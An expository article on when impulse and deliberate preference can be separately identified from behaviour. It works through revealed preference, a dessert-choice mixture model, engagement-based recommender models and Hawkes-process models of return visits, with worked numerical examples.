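# Separating impulse from deliberate preference in observed behaviour: when the two components can be identified

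## Two causes behind one choice, and what it means to identify them

A person's choices are mixed evidence of what the person wants. Some follow from a considered view of what would be good to have or do, and others come from a momentary pull, such as the smell of food or the next video in a feed. The identification problem for impulse and preference is to determine when an observer who sees only the choices can infer each influence separately, and when two quite different mixtures would have produced the same choices. Economists face this problem when they study saving and dieting, and engineers face it when they build recommender systems, which select posts, videos or products for each user.

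### Reading wants off choices

The usual way to infer what people want from their behaviour is revealed preference. If someone takes an apple when a pear was also on offer, the observer infers that they prefer the apple. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference purely in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", so that it involved no claim about mental states. Economists have largely not followed him that far, according to the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most now treat a preference as something in the mind, for which choices are evidence. The difference matters here because people can choose against their own preferences only on the psychological reading.

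Regretted choices suggest that people sometimes act on impulse against their deliberate preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who reasons by revealed preference refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl away, but the number of chips eaten is the same in either case. Online platforms make a similar inference when they use clicks and viewing time to estimate what users want. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues note that when experimenters induced people to stay off social media, those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

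Impulse is only one reason why people's choices differ from their interests. *How are preferences revealed*, a paper by the economist John Beshears and colleagues, lists five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice (leaving a default in place), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Impulse bears most directly on the last of these, as when someone enjoys eating chips now and regrets it later.

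### Two influences, not two organs

To model such conflicts, researchers split behaviour into two components. The deliberate component, or System 2, follows the person's considered, longer-term preferences. The impulse component, or System 1, responds to immediate appeal, whatever the person wants on reflection. Utility in these models measures how well an outcome satisfies the deliberate preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that these are the person's "actual" preferences, but this is open to dispute.

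The labels come from dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. Psychologists disagree about whether the division is real. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defended it against critics such as Osman, who held that the evidence for two systems is also consistent with one. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, found no good evidence to decide whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. A review by Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, reports that speed, automaticity and lack of awareness do not always occur together, and that brain studies point to interacting networks more than to separate systems.

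The statistical models don't depend on settling this dispute, because they require only two influences on behaviour, not two separate mental systems that produce them. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, describe their two-part model as a simplification of the psychology. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, go further and offer interpretations of their formula that involve no second system. It could describe someone who sometimes remembers which option was best and otherwise picks loosely among the options, or someone who follows a published ranking on some days and ignores it on others.

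De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed the evidence from logical, moral and prosocial reasoning and found no solid support for the idea that certain answers can be reached only by deliberation. Dual-process theorists had often assumed this about, for example, the logically correct answer to a reasoning puzzle. An observer therefore has little reason to label a choice deliberate merely because it looks sensible, since people can reach for fruit without thinking and order cake after careful thought.

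### Estimation, and why more data help

Suppose someone chooses between cake and fruit after lunch every day, and takes cake on 60 of 100 days. Each day's choice is independent of the others, and the chance of cake is always some fixed number k. The record is observational data, meaning that no experimenter set the conditions.

A statistical model assigns a probability to every possible record, and those probabilities depend on one or more unknown numbers, the parameters. Write θ for the parameters and P_θ for the probabilities that follow from them. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed record if that value were the true one:

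L(θ) = P_θ(observed data)

For the dessert record this comes to L(k) = k⁶⁰ × (1 − k)⁴⁰. The record is about seven and a half times as probable if k is 0.6 as it is if k is 0.5. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value under which the record was most probable:

θ̂ = the value of θ that makes L(θ) largest

Here the answer is the observed share, 0.6. After 100 days that estimate is still rough, and a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7 would be compatible with it. After 10,000 days with the same share, the range shrinks to about 0.59 to 0.61. An estimator with this property, one that approaches the true value as the number of observations n grows, is consistent:

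θ̂ₙ → θ as n → ∞

The error that shrinks in this way is sampling error, and patience cures it.

### One record, two people

The trouble is that k was never the quantity of interest. The observer wants to know which dessert the person prefers on reflection, and how often that preference governs the choice. Let α be the share of choices made deliberately, and let c be the chance that the person takes cake when acting on impulse. If deliberate choices always go to the preferred dessert, then for a person who prefers fruit

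k = (1 − α) × c

and for a person who prefers cake

k = α + (1 − α) × c.

This is the two-option case of the formula that Masatlioglu and Vu use. Now consider someone who prefers fruit, deliberates over 25% of choices, and takes cake 80% of the time when acting on impulse. All the cake comes from the impulsive 75%, so the overall share is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Next consider someone who prefers cake, deliberates over 20% of choices, and is indifferent on impulse, taking cake half the time. Deliberation contributes 0.20 and impulse contributes 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which again makes 0.60. Many other combinations do as well:

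| Preferred on reflection | Deliberate share α | Chance of cake on impulse c | Overall share of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 |
| Fruit | 0.04 | 0.625 | 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.60 |
| Cake | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Cake | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60 |

The people in this table would want different things from whoever runs the canteen. The fruit-lovers take cake against their preference on 60% of days and might be grateful if it were out of sight. The cake-lovers go against their preference on the 40% of days when they take fruit.

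Statisticians call two parameter values observationally equivalent when they imply exactly the same probabilities for every possible record. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) writes the relation compactly:

θ ~ θ′ if P_θ = P_θ′

A model is identifiable when no two different parameter values stand in that relation:

if P_θ = P_θ′, then θ = θ′

The dessert model fails this test. Its likelihood depends on α, c and the preferred dessert only through k, so every row of the table has the same likelihood and maximum likelihood cannot choose between them. No other method would help, because the fruit-lover and the cake-lover produce data with the same distribution. An estimator that converges to some value for one must converge to the same value for the other, and that value can be right for at most one of them. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the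 many meanings of identification in econometrics, gives the general rule that no consistent estimator exists for a parameter that is not identified.

A longer record does not solve the problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction between sampling error and identification to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949, Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which the observer knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite record could supply, and asks what remains unknown. Here, the observer would know that k is exactly 0.6 but still not know which dessert the person prefers. Manski compares such cases to a survey in which some people do not answer, so interviewing more people brings in more missing answers as well as more answers. Similarly, no entry in the dessert record shows whether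 the person was deliberating that day, and entries for additional days would lack the same information.

Non-identifiability does not mean that the record is worthless. Whichever dessert the person prefers, they take it on every deliberate occasion, so its overall share must be at least α. Since the larger of the two shares is 60%, nobody who deliberates over 70% of their choices could have produced this record. If the preferred dessert is fruit, α can be at most 0.4. This is partial identification, in which unlimited data narrow the parameters to a set and not to a single value. With θ₀ for the true value, the identified set is

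{θ : P_θ = P_θ₀},

that is, everything observationally equivalent to the truth. Manski notes that splitting a mixture into its components has been a known case of partial identification since 1953, when the sociologists Duncan and Davis demonstrated it with a numerical example. In the dessert case the set is wide, and it contains both answers to the question that matters most to the canteen.

### What it takes to separate them

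Manski summarises empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions". An observer who wants a sharper conclusion about the desserts therefore needs more variation in the data or further assumptions.

Knowing how often impulse leads to cake would help the observer more than knowing α, the deliberate share. Suppose the observer knew that the person chooses cake 80% of the time when acting on impulse. A cake-lover with that impulse would take cake on at least 80% of days, which is more than the record shows, so the person must prefer fruit, and α must be 0.25. If the observer knew only that α is 0.25, the preference would still be unknown, because the record fits both a fruit-lover whose impulse goes to cake 80% of the time and a cake-lover whose impulse goes to cake about 47% of the time.

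The observer might also assume that impulse favours whatever the person prefers on reflection, a special case that Masatlioglu and Vu call consistency. The majority choice is then the preferred one, so the person prefers cake, and α is below 0.2. But this assumption rules out conflict between impulse and reflective preference, which was the reason for asking the question, and it would lead the host to refill the chips. This is an example of what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which states that stronger assumptions make the inferences based on them less credible.

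Variation in the data can also help identify the two causes, with fewer assumptions, as an old example from economics shows. The price and quantity of a good depend on both supply and demand, just as a mixed choice depends on both impulse and deliberate preference. Lewbel recounts how the economist Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped the wrong way, was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. The standard remedy is to find something that shifts one curve but not the other. For example, if buyers' incomes affect demand but not supply, the prices and quantities observed as incomes change all lie along the supply curve. If incomes don't affect demand, the supply curve remains unidentified.

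The dessert equivalent would be a circumstance that changes how often the person deliberates without changing what they do on impulse. Suppose α drops to 0.10 on hurried days. The fruit-lover with a c of 0.80 would then take cake on 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of days, up from 60%. The cake-lover with a c of 0.50 would take it on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55% of days, down from 60%. The two people are indistinguishable on ordinary days, but hurry moves their choices in opposite directions. This inference assumes that hurry doesn't affect impulse. If hurry also raised the cake-lover's chance of taking cake on impulse from 50% to about 69%, that person would reach 72% too. The new variation therefore separates the two components only when combined with an assumption about what stays fixed.

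## Why time spent cannot separate enjoyment from compulsion

An online platform has a fuller record than the canteen in the dessert example, because it logs how many posts or videos a person goes through before leaving. This session length is one measure of engagement, the general term for measured use of a product. Platform operators tend to assume that longer sessions are happier ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues built a model to find out when they are right. The model assumes that the platform wants to maximise its users' utility, so any harm in it comes from misreading behaviour.

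### A session in two phases

In the model, a person takes in a stream of items one after another. Four numbers govern what happens:

- v, the value of an average item by the standard of the deliberate component, for as long as the person still wants more;
- W, the outside option, or what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes;
- q, the span, which is the chance after each item that the person, on reflection, still wants another;
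- p, the moreishness, which is the chance that an item's immediate appeal carries the person on to the next one, whatever they want on reflection.

If the latest item has immediate appeal, the person continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, they stop to think, and leave if they have had enough.

A session therefore has two phases. At first the person still wants more, so they stay whether or not they stop to think. This phase lasts exactly k items with probability qᵏ⁻¹(1 − q), which is a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − q). Then comes a phase in which the person wants nothing further but cannot leave until an item fails to carry them on. It lasts j items with probability pʲ(1 − p), and its mean is p/(1 − p). It can also last no time at all, if the last wanted item had no pull. Adding the two means gives

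expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted one costs W, so

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The person foresees all this and does not open the app whenever the expected utility of a visit is negative. Once they open it, they cannot resist the next item.

Revealed preference works when p is zero. The second term of each formula then disappears, so for content of a given value, longer sessions come only from a longer span and mean more utility.

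### Engagement that rises until the user quits

Suppose v is 4, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform adjusts its content in a way that raises only the moreishness. The formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Expected utility of a visit | Mean session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9375 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.95 | −4 | no visits |

The operators see only the right-hand column. Every change seems to be an improvement until the user abruptly quits, or goes "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. The most engaging version of the product leaves the user with nothing, and this does not depend on the numbers chosen. While a visit still has positive utility the person keeps coming, and a slightly higher p makes their sessions longer, so no such point can be the maximum. Past the point of zero utility there are no sessions. The maximum must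 therefore lie exactly where utility runs out, at

p = 1 − W / ((v − W)/(1 − q) + W)

which is 15/16, or 0.9375, in the example.

The same early trend could have arisen if the platform had kept p at zero and raised the value and span of its content, in which case utility would have risen along with engagement. Mixed cases are probably more common, since content with immediate appeal may also be better. Suppose that each rise of 0.1 in p comes with a rise of 0.08 in v. Utility then climbs from 15 to a peak of 16 at p = 0.5, where sessions average 6 items. Engagement peaks at about 24 items, with p near 0.95, but by then utility has fallen to zero. Some moreishness was good for this user, so a rule of minimising it would have been wrong.

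### What the full distribution reveals

A platform has the length of every session, which is more informative than an average. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the platform still cannot tell high span from high moreishness by in-session behaviour alone. The two-phase structure lets us work out exactly how much remains hidden.

The tool is the generating function, which packs a whole distribution into one expression by multiplying the probability of each length t by zᵗ and adding up the results. Two distributions are the same if and only if their generating functions are the same, and for a sum of independent variables the functions multiply. The wanted phase has the function (1 − q)z/(1 − qz), and the unwanted phase has (1 − p)/(1 − pz). For the length of the session, then,

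G(z) = z(1 − p)(1 − q) / ((1 − pz)(1 − qz))

Exchanging p and q leaves this expression unchanged. The symmetry follows from a step in one of the paper's proofs, where session length plus one is the sum of two geometric variables.

Two people both have a v of 4 and a W of 1. One, the enthusiast, has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5. The other, the captive, has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.8.

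| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Mean length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Captive (q = 0.5, p = 0.8) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

For both of them, 10% of sessions last one item, 13% last two, 12.9% last three, and the percentages match at every other length too, so no statistical test on session lengths could distinguish them.

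Unlimited data on session lengths do, however, narrow p and q to a single pair of numbers, whereas the dessert record fitted endless combinations. The share of one-item sessions is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the share of two-item sessions is that number times p + q. Dividing 13% by 10% gives p + q = 1.3, so pq = 0.4. The two parameters are therefore the roots of x² − 1.3x + 0.4 = 0, which are 0.5 and 0.8. The lengths don't determine which value is p and which is q, an ambiguity known as a label swap. In the example, one assignment gives one unwanted item per session and the other gives four.

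Pharmacologists meet the same problem in blood samples. A swallowed drug enters the blood at one rate and leaves it at another, and swapping the two rates can produce the same concentration curve. In *Classical structural identifiability methodology applied to low-dimensional dynamic systems in receptor theory*, White, Rottschäfer and Bridge (2023) show that an absorption rate of 0.7 and an elimination rate of 0.25, with 35% of the dose reaching the blood, produce exactly the same curve as rates of 0.25 and 0.7 with 98% reaching it. They call this local identifiability, meaning that several isolated solutions fit. *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* includes a reference phase with an intravenous dose among its remedies. A drug given this way skips absorption, so its curve shows elimination alone. A platform would need something comparable, such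 as a change that affects only one of the two phases.

Even a correct labelling would not give the user's utility, because G(z) does not depend on v. Once a person has decided to visit, the value of the items does not affect how long they stay. The decision to visit does put a lower bound on v, since the person would not have come if they expected negative utility. The enthusiast's visits imply that v is at least 1.2 times W, and the captive's imply that it is at least 3 times W. An observer who knew that v was 2 and W was 1 could therefore rule out the captive, who would not have visited with those values.

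### If interest fades steadily

The label swap depends on how the person's interest ends. In the basic model, it ends all at once, at a random moment. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction γ of the one before. In that version, there is a definite point at which the person wants to stop. They always continue up to it, and after it they leave at the first item that doesn't trigger an impulse to continue.

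Sessions now have a minimum length, which reveals the stopping point. Past that minimum, each further item follows with probability p, so the rate at which longer sessions become rarer gives the moreishness directly, with no other parameter to swap it with. But session lengths still don't reveal utility, because different combinations of value and fading interest lead to the same stopping point. Take W = 1 and p = 0.5. Suppose one person values the first item at 4 and their interest falls to 80% of its previous level after each item, while another values the first item at 2 and their interest falls to 90%. Both always consume at least six items, and seven on average. Their session lengths have the same distribution, but their expected utilities are about 8.6 and 3.3.

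Engagement also changes less smoothly in this version. As moreishness increases, the person plans to stop earlier because they fear what comes after. Mean length therefore rises for a while, drops by one item when the planned stopping point moves earlier, and then rises again.

But an observer can't rely on the floor. If the stopping point varies from day to day, short and long plans become hard to tell apart. If it follows a geometric distribution, the result is the basic model again, including the swap.

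Real sessions may fit neither the enthusiast nor the captive. In the basic model, both start with a 10% chance of leaving after the current item, and that chance rises towards 20% as the session goes on. *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (Vasiloudis, Vahabi and colleagues, 2017) examined about four million sessions on a music service. For 44% of users, the fitted curves implied that sessions became less likely to end the longer they lasted, although the paper cautions that sampling variation could account for some of the differences between users. The model could still hold if people arrive in different moods. Sessions begun in a short-session mood would end early, so the remaining sessions would increasingly be the long ones. This would make identification harder, because each mood has its own p and q and its own label swap, so two moods would allow four readings of the same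 data.

### When engagement is a fair proxy

Engagement can still be a useful guide, depending on the range of content a platform can choose from, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content manifold. They prove that if the most engaging content available is not the content with the highest utility, it must either be more moreish than the highest-utility content or have a longer span and a lower value.

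A user can stay longer and get less value even without acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone looking for a tutorial video. If W is 1, a single clear video worth 10 gives a utility of 9. Five muddled videos worth 2 each give a utility of only 5 but keep the person watching five times as long. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also finds that optimising for engagement can cause large utility losses. It proposes showing high-risk, high-reward items next to popular ones, which addresses too little exploration rather than compulsion.

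Both routes to failure close if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Let m be the highest moreishness on offer, and let every item type's value lie within ε of some v₀. The utility a user loses when the platform maximises engagement is then at most

2ε × (mean length under the best content) + m(v₀ + ε)/(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, ε = 0.1, v₀ = 4 and a mean length of 6, the loss is at most about 1.7, out of a utility of around 17 or more. The paper compares such content to salad and the opposite kind to junk food.

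A platform cannot check these conditions with the same data that led it to seek a proxy. Session lengths help only when both numbers in the unordered pair are small, because p is then small whichever number it is. Long sessions require at least one large number, and the conclusion then depends on which number is p.

Page design matters as well as content. When a site offers several previews at once, any of them may catch the person's eye. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. More options also give a person who stops to think something better to choose. In the paper's calculations, maximising engagement usually leads to a longer menu than the user would want. In one constructed case, however, the user is better off with two options but more engaged with one, because the wider choice makes them pickier and they sometimes leave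 at once. So no simple correction, such as always offering fewer options than would maximise engagement, works in every case.

### How a little extra data helps

Session lengths already give the pair of numbers, so the additional data only have to show which number is which. A small sample may be enough for that, which makes the proposal of Kleinberg and colleagues practical. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than behavioural records, too few to guide every decision, but they could use the answers to find out what kind of content they have.

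Suppose a survey after each session gives a noisy measure of its utility. In the model, utility eventually rises with session length if span exceeds moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span. After a one-item session, the enthusiast and the captive have both gained 3. After a twenty-item session, the enthusiast has gained about 53 on average, while the captive has lost about 9. The captive's utility peaks at three or four items and turns negative beyond ten. Even very noisy answers would reveal the gap between the two at twenty items, if people answer from the deliberate point of view. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) makes a similar but weaker assumption, that ratings reflect an item's lasting worth more than choices do.

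A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. The enthusiast wanted five of the six items, and the captive wanted two. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) collected such answers from 21 people, mostly undergraduates, over 1,445 social media sessions in one week. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and including the gap halved the effect of length. That fits the model, in which length alone is a poor guide. However, participants rated the gap and their regret in the same short survey, so someone annoyed with themselves might have rated both higher.

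Changing the interface can help separate enjoyment from compulsion without asking users. Suppose a platform replaces a random tenth of the items with a suggested break, which has no value, never draws the person on to the next item, and never satisfies their wish for content. In the model, mixing content averages its parameters, so the enthusiast's span becomes 0.82 and moreishness 0.45, while the captive's become 0.55 and 0.72. Counting breaks as items, the enthusiast's sessions lengthen slightly, from 6 to 6.4, while the captive's shrink to 4.8. The breaks also raise the captive's utility from 2 to 3.2 and lower the enthusiast's by about 0.4.

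Autoplay works in the opposite direction, since it makes the person less likely to stop and think. In an experiment with 76 Netflix users in the United States, *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced viewing. Turning it off also adds a small chore, which may have led some people to skip an episode they would have been glad to see, so the reduction alone does not show that the lost viewing was unwanted. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that such inferences rest on the designer's intuition about what a feature does, which data alone cannot supply. The dessert example required the same sort of assumption about hurried lunches.

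### What the decision to visit adds

Impulse has no part in the decision to open the app, at least in this model. That makes visits more informative than anything that happens during them. Rearranging the utility formula gives

expected utility = v/(1 − q) − W × (expected length)

As the outside option improves, there comes a point W* at which the person stops visiting. There the expected utility is zero, so v/(1 − q) must equal W* times the expected length. Substituting this back,

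expected utility = (W* − W) × (expected length)

The enthusiast would keep visiting until the alternative was worth 3.33 per item, and the captive only until it was worth 1.33. With W at 1 and a mean length of 6, the formula gives their utilities as 14 and 2. An observer who knew this threshold, W*, could calculate the utilities without knowing which number was the span and which the moreishness. The choice of whether to visit therefore reveals preference, even though the length of the visit does not.

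Finding W* requires outside options that vary. If a person's alternatives never change, their visits show only that visiting is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore look at a whole population. In one of their illustrations, the value of the outside option, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, span is fixed at 0.5, and value rises with moreishness, p, from 1 towards 1.7. When p is zero, everyone visits and sessions average 2 items. At p = 0.5, 80% visit and sessions average 3 items. At p = 0.8, sessions average 6 items but only 4% visit, so an analyst who tracked only the session lengths of active users would report that engagement had tripled.

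People can also use refusals to influence what they see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to users who know that an algorithm is learning from them. They decide deliberately whether to engage with an item, and impulse determines for how long. If someone spends three times as long on a tempting item as on the one they would prefer, the algorithm has reason to stop offering the tempting item only if they turn it down more than two-thirds of the time. Refusing that often is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, reduces how far ahead they need to look.

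This assumes that visits are deliberate, but some are not. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a video that a friend has shared on another site, which draws the person into a session before they have a chance to decline. A notification might have a similar effect. If impulse starts visits as well as prolonging them, then the number of visits also reflects both impulse and deliberate preference. An observer would need another way to tell the two kinds of visit apart, such as how soon after the previous visit each kind tends to occur.

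## Recovering both components from the timing of return visits

Agarwal and colleagues try to tell the two kinds of visit apart by their timing. They assume that a session someone values on reflection keeps drawing them back for a long time, while a merely tempting one draws them back only briefly. If so, the times when a person opens an app contain information about both influences, even though no visit is labelled. Agarwal and colleagues also replace the all-or-nothing choice between visiting and quitting in Kleinberg and colleagues' model with a rate of visits that rises and falls with what the person has recently seen.

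### Visits that trigger visits

The model is a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists took it up because earthquakes trigger aftershocks in this way. Its central quantity is the intensity λ(t), the rate at which events occur at time t given everything that happened earlier. Over a short interval of length dt, the chance of an event is about λ(t) × dt. In the most common version, the intensity of visits to an app would be

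λ(t) = μ + Σ a r exp(−r(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all earlier visits, and tᵢ is the time of visit i. The baseline μ is the rate of visits that no earlier visit triggered. Each visit adds a jump of height a × r to the intensity, and the jump then decays at rate r. The area under the decaying curve is a, which makes a the average number of further visits that one visit triggers directly.

*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent way to build the process. Some visits arrive spontaneously at rate μ. Every visit then triggers a random number of further visits, called its "offspring", with mean a, and these have offspring of their own. If a is below 1, each chain of offspring eventually ends. One visit then leads on average to a/(1 − a) later visits, counting indirect ones, and the long-run rate of visits is μ/(1 − a). If a is 1 or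 more, the visits do not settle to a steady rate.

A platform's log contains the times of the visits but not the family tree. The likelihood of a log with visits at t₁ to tₙ, over a period of length T, is

L = λ(t₁) × … × λ(tₙ) × exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

The first part is large when the intensity was high at the times of the visits. The exponential is the probability that no visits occurred at any other time, so it penalises parameter values that predict visits the person did not make. Both parts use the total intensity, so there is no need to decide which visit triggered which.

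Agarwal and colleagues give each visit two effects instead of one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁ᵢ r₁ exp(−r₁(t − tᵢ)) + a₂ᵢ r₂ exp(−r₂(t − tᵢ))], with r₁ > r₂

The first term inside the brackets is the impulse effect, which fades fast, and the second is the utility effect, which fades slowly. The sizes a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ depend on what the person saw during visit i, but the decay rates r₁ and r₂ are the same for all of that person's visits.

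### The same number of returns at different times

Suppose r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1 per day, so that the impulse effect halves about every 4 hours and the utility effect about every 17 hours. Session A has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and session B has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each session triggers 0.5 further visits on average. Someone with a baseline of 0.3 visits a day would settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits a day whether all their sessions were like A or all were like B, so an analyst who only counted visits could not tell the two cases apart.

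The extra visits come at different times, though. This is how much each session adds to the intensity as time passes:

| Days since the session | Added by session A | Added by session B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.700 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Session A has the larger effect for about the first eleven hours, and session B does after that. Of the visits that A triggers directly, 77% come within half a day, compared with 49% for B. The area under the two curves is the same, so all the evidence comes from their shapes.

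A single return is weak evidence about either component. For someone with the same baseline of 0.3 and no other recent sessions, a first return after 0.1 days is about 1.5 times as probable following session A as following session B, and a first return after two days is about 1.2 times as probable following B. Even the quick return after A has a one-in-five chance of being spontaneous. But the likelihood multiplies such ratios over hundreds or thousands of sessions, so small differences accumulate. An analyst can therefore estimate how many visits each component triggers on average without being able to tell which component triggered a particular visit.

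### From content to the person

If every visit had its own unrelated pair of sizes, each visit would add two unknowns, and there would be far too little data to estimate them. Agarwal and colleagues link the visits through their content. They describe each item by a list of numbers, its feature vector, which they assume the platform already knows. To get a session's vector, x, the observer averages its items' vectors and, in the simplest case, rescales the result to length 1. Three gossip videos therefore count the same as thirty. This simplification distinguishes the model from models of session length.

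The person has two vectors of their own, u₁ for moreishness and u₂ for utility, and these are what the observer wants to find. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues use as their main example, the sizes are

a₁ = (1 + x·u₁)/4 and a₂ = (1 + x·u₂)/4

The dot product x·u multiplies each feature of the content by the person's response to it and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features, gossip and tutorials. Session A was all gossip, so x = (1, 0), and session B was all tutorials, so x = (0, 1). Setting u₁ = (0.6, −0.6) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.6) then gives the sizes in the example.

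These vectors also predict visits for content the person has never seen. A mixed session with x = (0.6, 0.8) would trigger 0.22 visits through impulse and 0.28 through utility. Agarwal and colleagues propose that, once the platform has estimated u₂, it rank items by their dot product with u₂ alone, leaving out moreishness.

### Why the decay rates separate the components

Their theorem gives conditions under which no two sets of values for u₁, u₂, r₁ and r₂ imply the same triggering effect. The printed proof has a gap because it uses the symbol t for both the date of a visit and the time elapsed since then. At one step, a combination of the user vectors that changes with t has a dot product of zero with a content vector that also changes with t. The proof concludes that the combination must be zero, which does not follow because two vectors can both change and remain at right angles. But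 the two times are separate in the formula for the intensity, and the result holds if the proof also separates them.

Let s be the time elapsed since a visit, and suppose the record starts when the person opens an account. Until the first visit the intensity is just μ, so the distribution of the waiting time for that visit gives μ. Now take the cases in which the first visit had content x. Until the second visit, the intensity is μ + h(s), where

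h(s) = a₁r₁ exp(−r₁s) + a₂r₂ exp(−r₂s)

The content x is constant here, because what the person watched on Monday does not change afterwards. The intensity h(s) is the probability density of a second visit at elapsed time s, divided by the probability that no second visit has happened before then. The full distribution of the data therefore determines h(s) for every s.

Suppose that a second set of sizes and rates, marked with primes, gave the same curve. Subtracting one from the other gives

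a₁r₁ exp(−r₁s) + a₂r₂ exp(−r₂s) − a₁′r₁′ exp(−r₁′s) − a₂′r₂′ exp(−r₂′s) = 0 for every s > 0

Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them can be zero for every s only if all the weights are zero. If such a sum is zero for every s, it remains zero when multiplied by exp(rs), where r is the smallest rate. The term with rate r is then constant, while all the others shrink towards zero as s grows, so its weight must be zero. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that the other weights are zero too.

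None of the four sizes in the equation above is zero, so each term must cancel against a term with the same rate from the other set. The two sets therefore contain the same two rates, and since r₁ is by definition the larger, r₁′ = r₁ and r₂′ = r₂. For the terms to cancel, their sizes must also match, so a₁′ = a₁ and a₂′ = a₂. One kind of session is therefore enough to determine both decay rates and its own two sizes.

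In the table, the effect of session B falls by a factor of about 2.72 between the second and third days, which is what a decay rate of 1 predicts. By then the fast component has almost gone, so the height of the curve gives a₂. The observer could then subtract the slow component from the early part of the curve and read r₁ and a₁ from the fast component that remains.

Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a 1961 theorem by Henry Teicher on mixtures of exponential distributions. Mixing two fixed chances of choosing cake, as in the dessert record, just gives another fixed chance, but mixing two different exponential curves never gives a single exponential curve.

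Each kind of content gives one linear equation for each user vector. Since a₁ = (1 + x·u₁)/4, the equation for u₁ is x·u₁ = 4a₁ − 1, and the one for u₂ is similar. Session A gives the first coordinate of each vector, and session B gives the second. With d features, d sessions whose content vectors x are linearly independent determine both user vectors.

### What each assumption contributes

The argument depends most on the decay rates being unequal. If r₁ and r₂ were both equal to r, the curve would be (a₁ + a₂) r exp(−rs). The data would then determine only the sum of the sizes, so sessions A and B would look alike at every elapsed time.

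The user vectors must have norms (lengths) below 1. Together with the rescaling of the content, this keeps the size of each component strictly between 0 and 0.5. Both components must be present because an absent component has no decay rate to find, and the lower bound ensures that they are. The upper bound keeps the sum of the two sizes below 1, so the families of triggered visits die out.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that sizes depend linearly on known features, so each size gives an equation for the user vectors. They expect the result to hold for any one-to-one link, and the derivation supports this, because an observer who knows the link can invert it to get x·u₁ and continue as before. The assumption that the features are known is harder to relax. If the platform's vectors leave out something that affects the person, such as a presenter they dislike, the equations are wrong however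 many sessions there are.

The content must also span every feature dimension, which Agarwal and colleagues compare to the requirement for linear regression. Suppose the platform always served gossip and tutorials in equal parts, so that x was always about (0.71, 0.71). The positive and negative responses in the example would cancel, and both sizes would be 0.25. They would also be 0.25 for a person with u₁ = u₂ = (0, 0), whose returns don't depend on content at all. The observer would know how the mix affects the person, but not the separate effects of gossip and tutorials.

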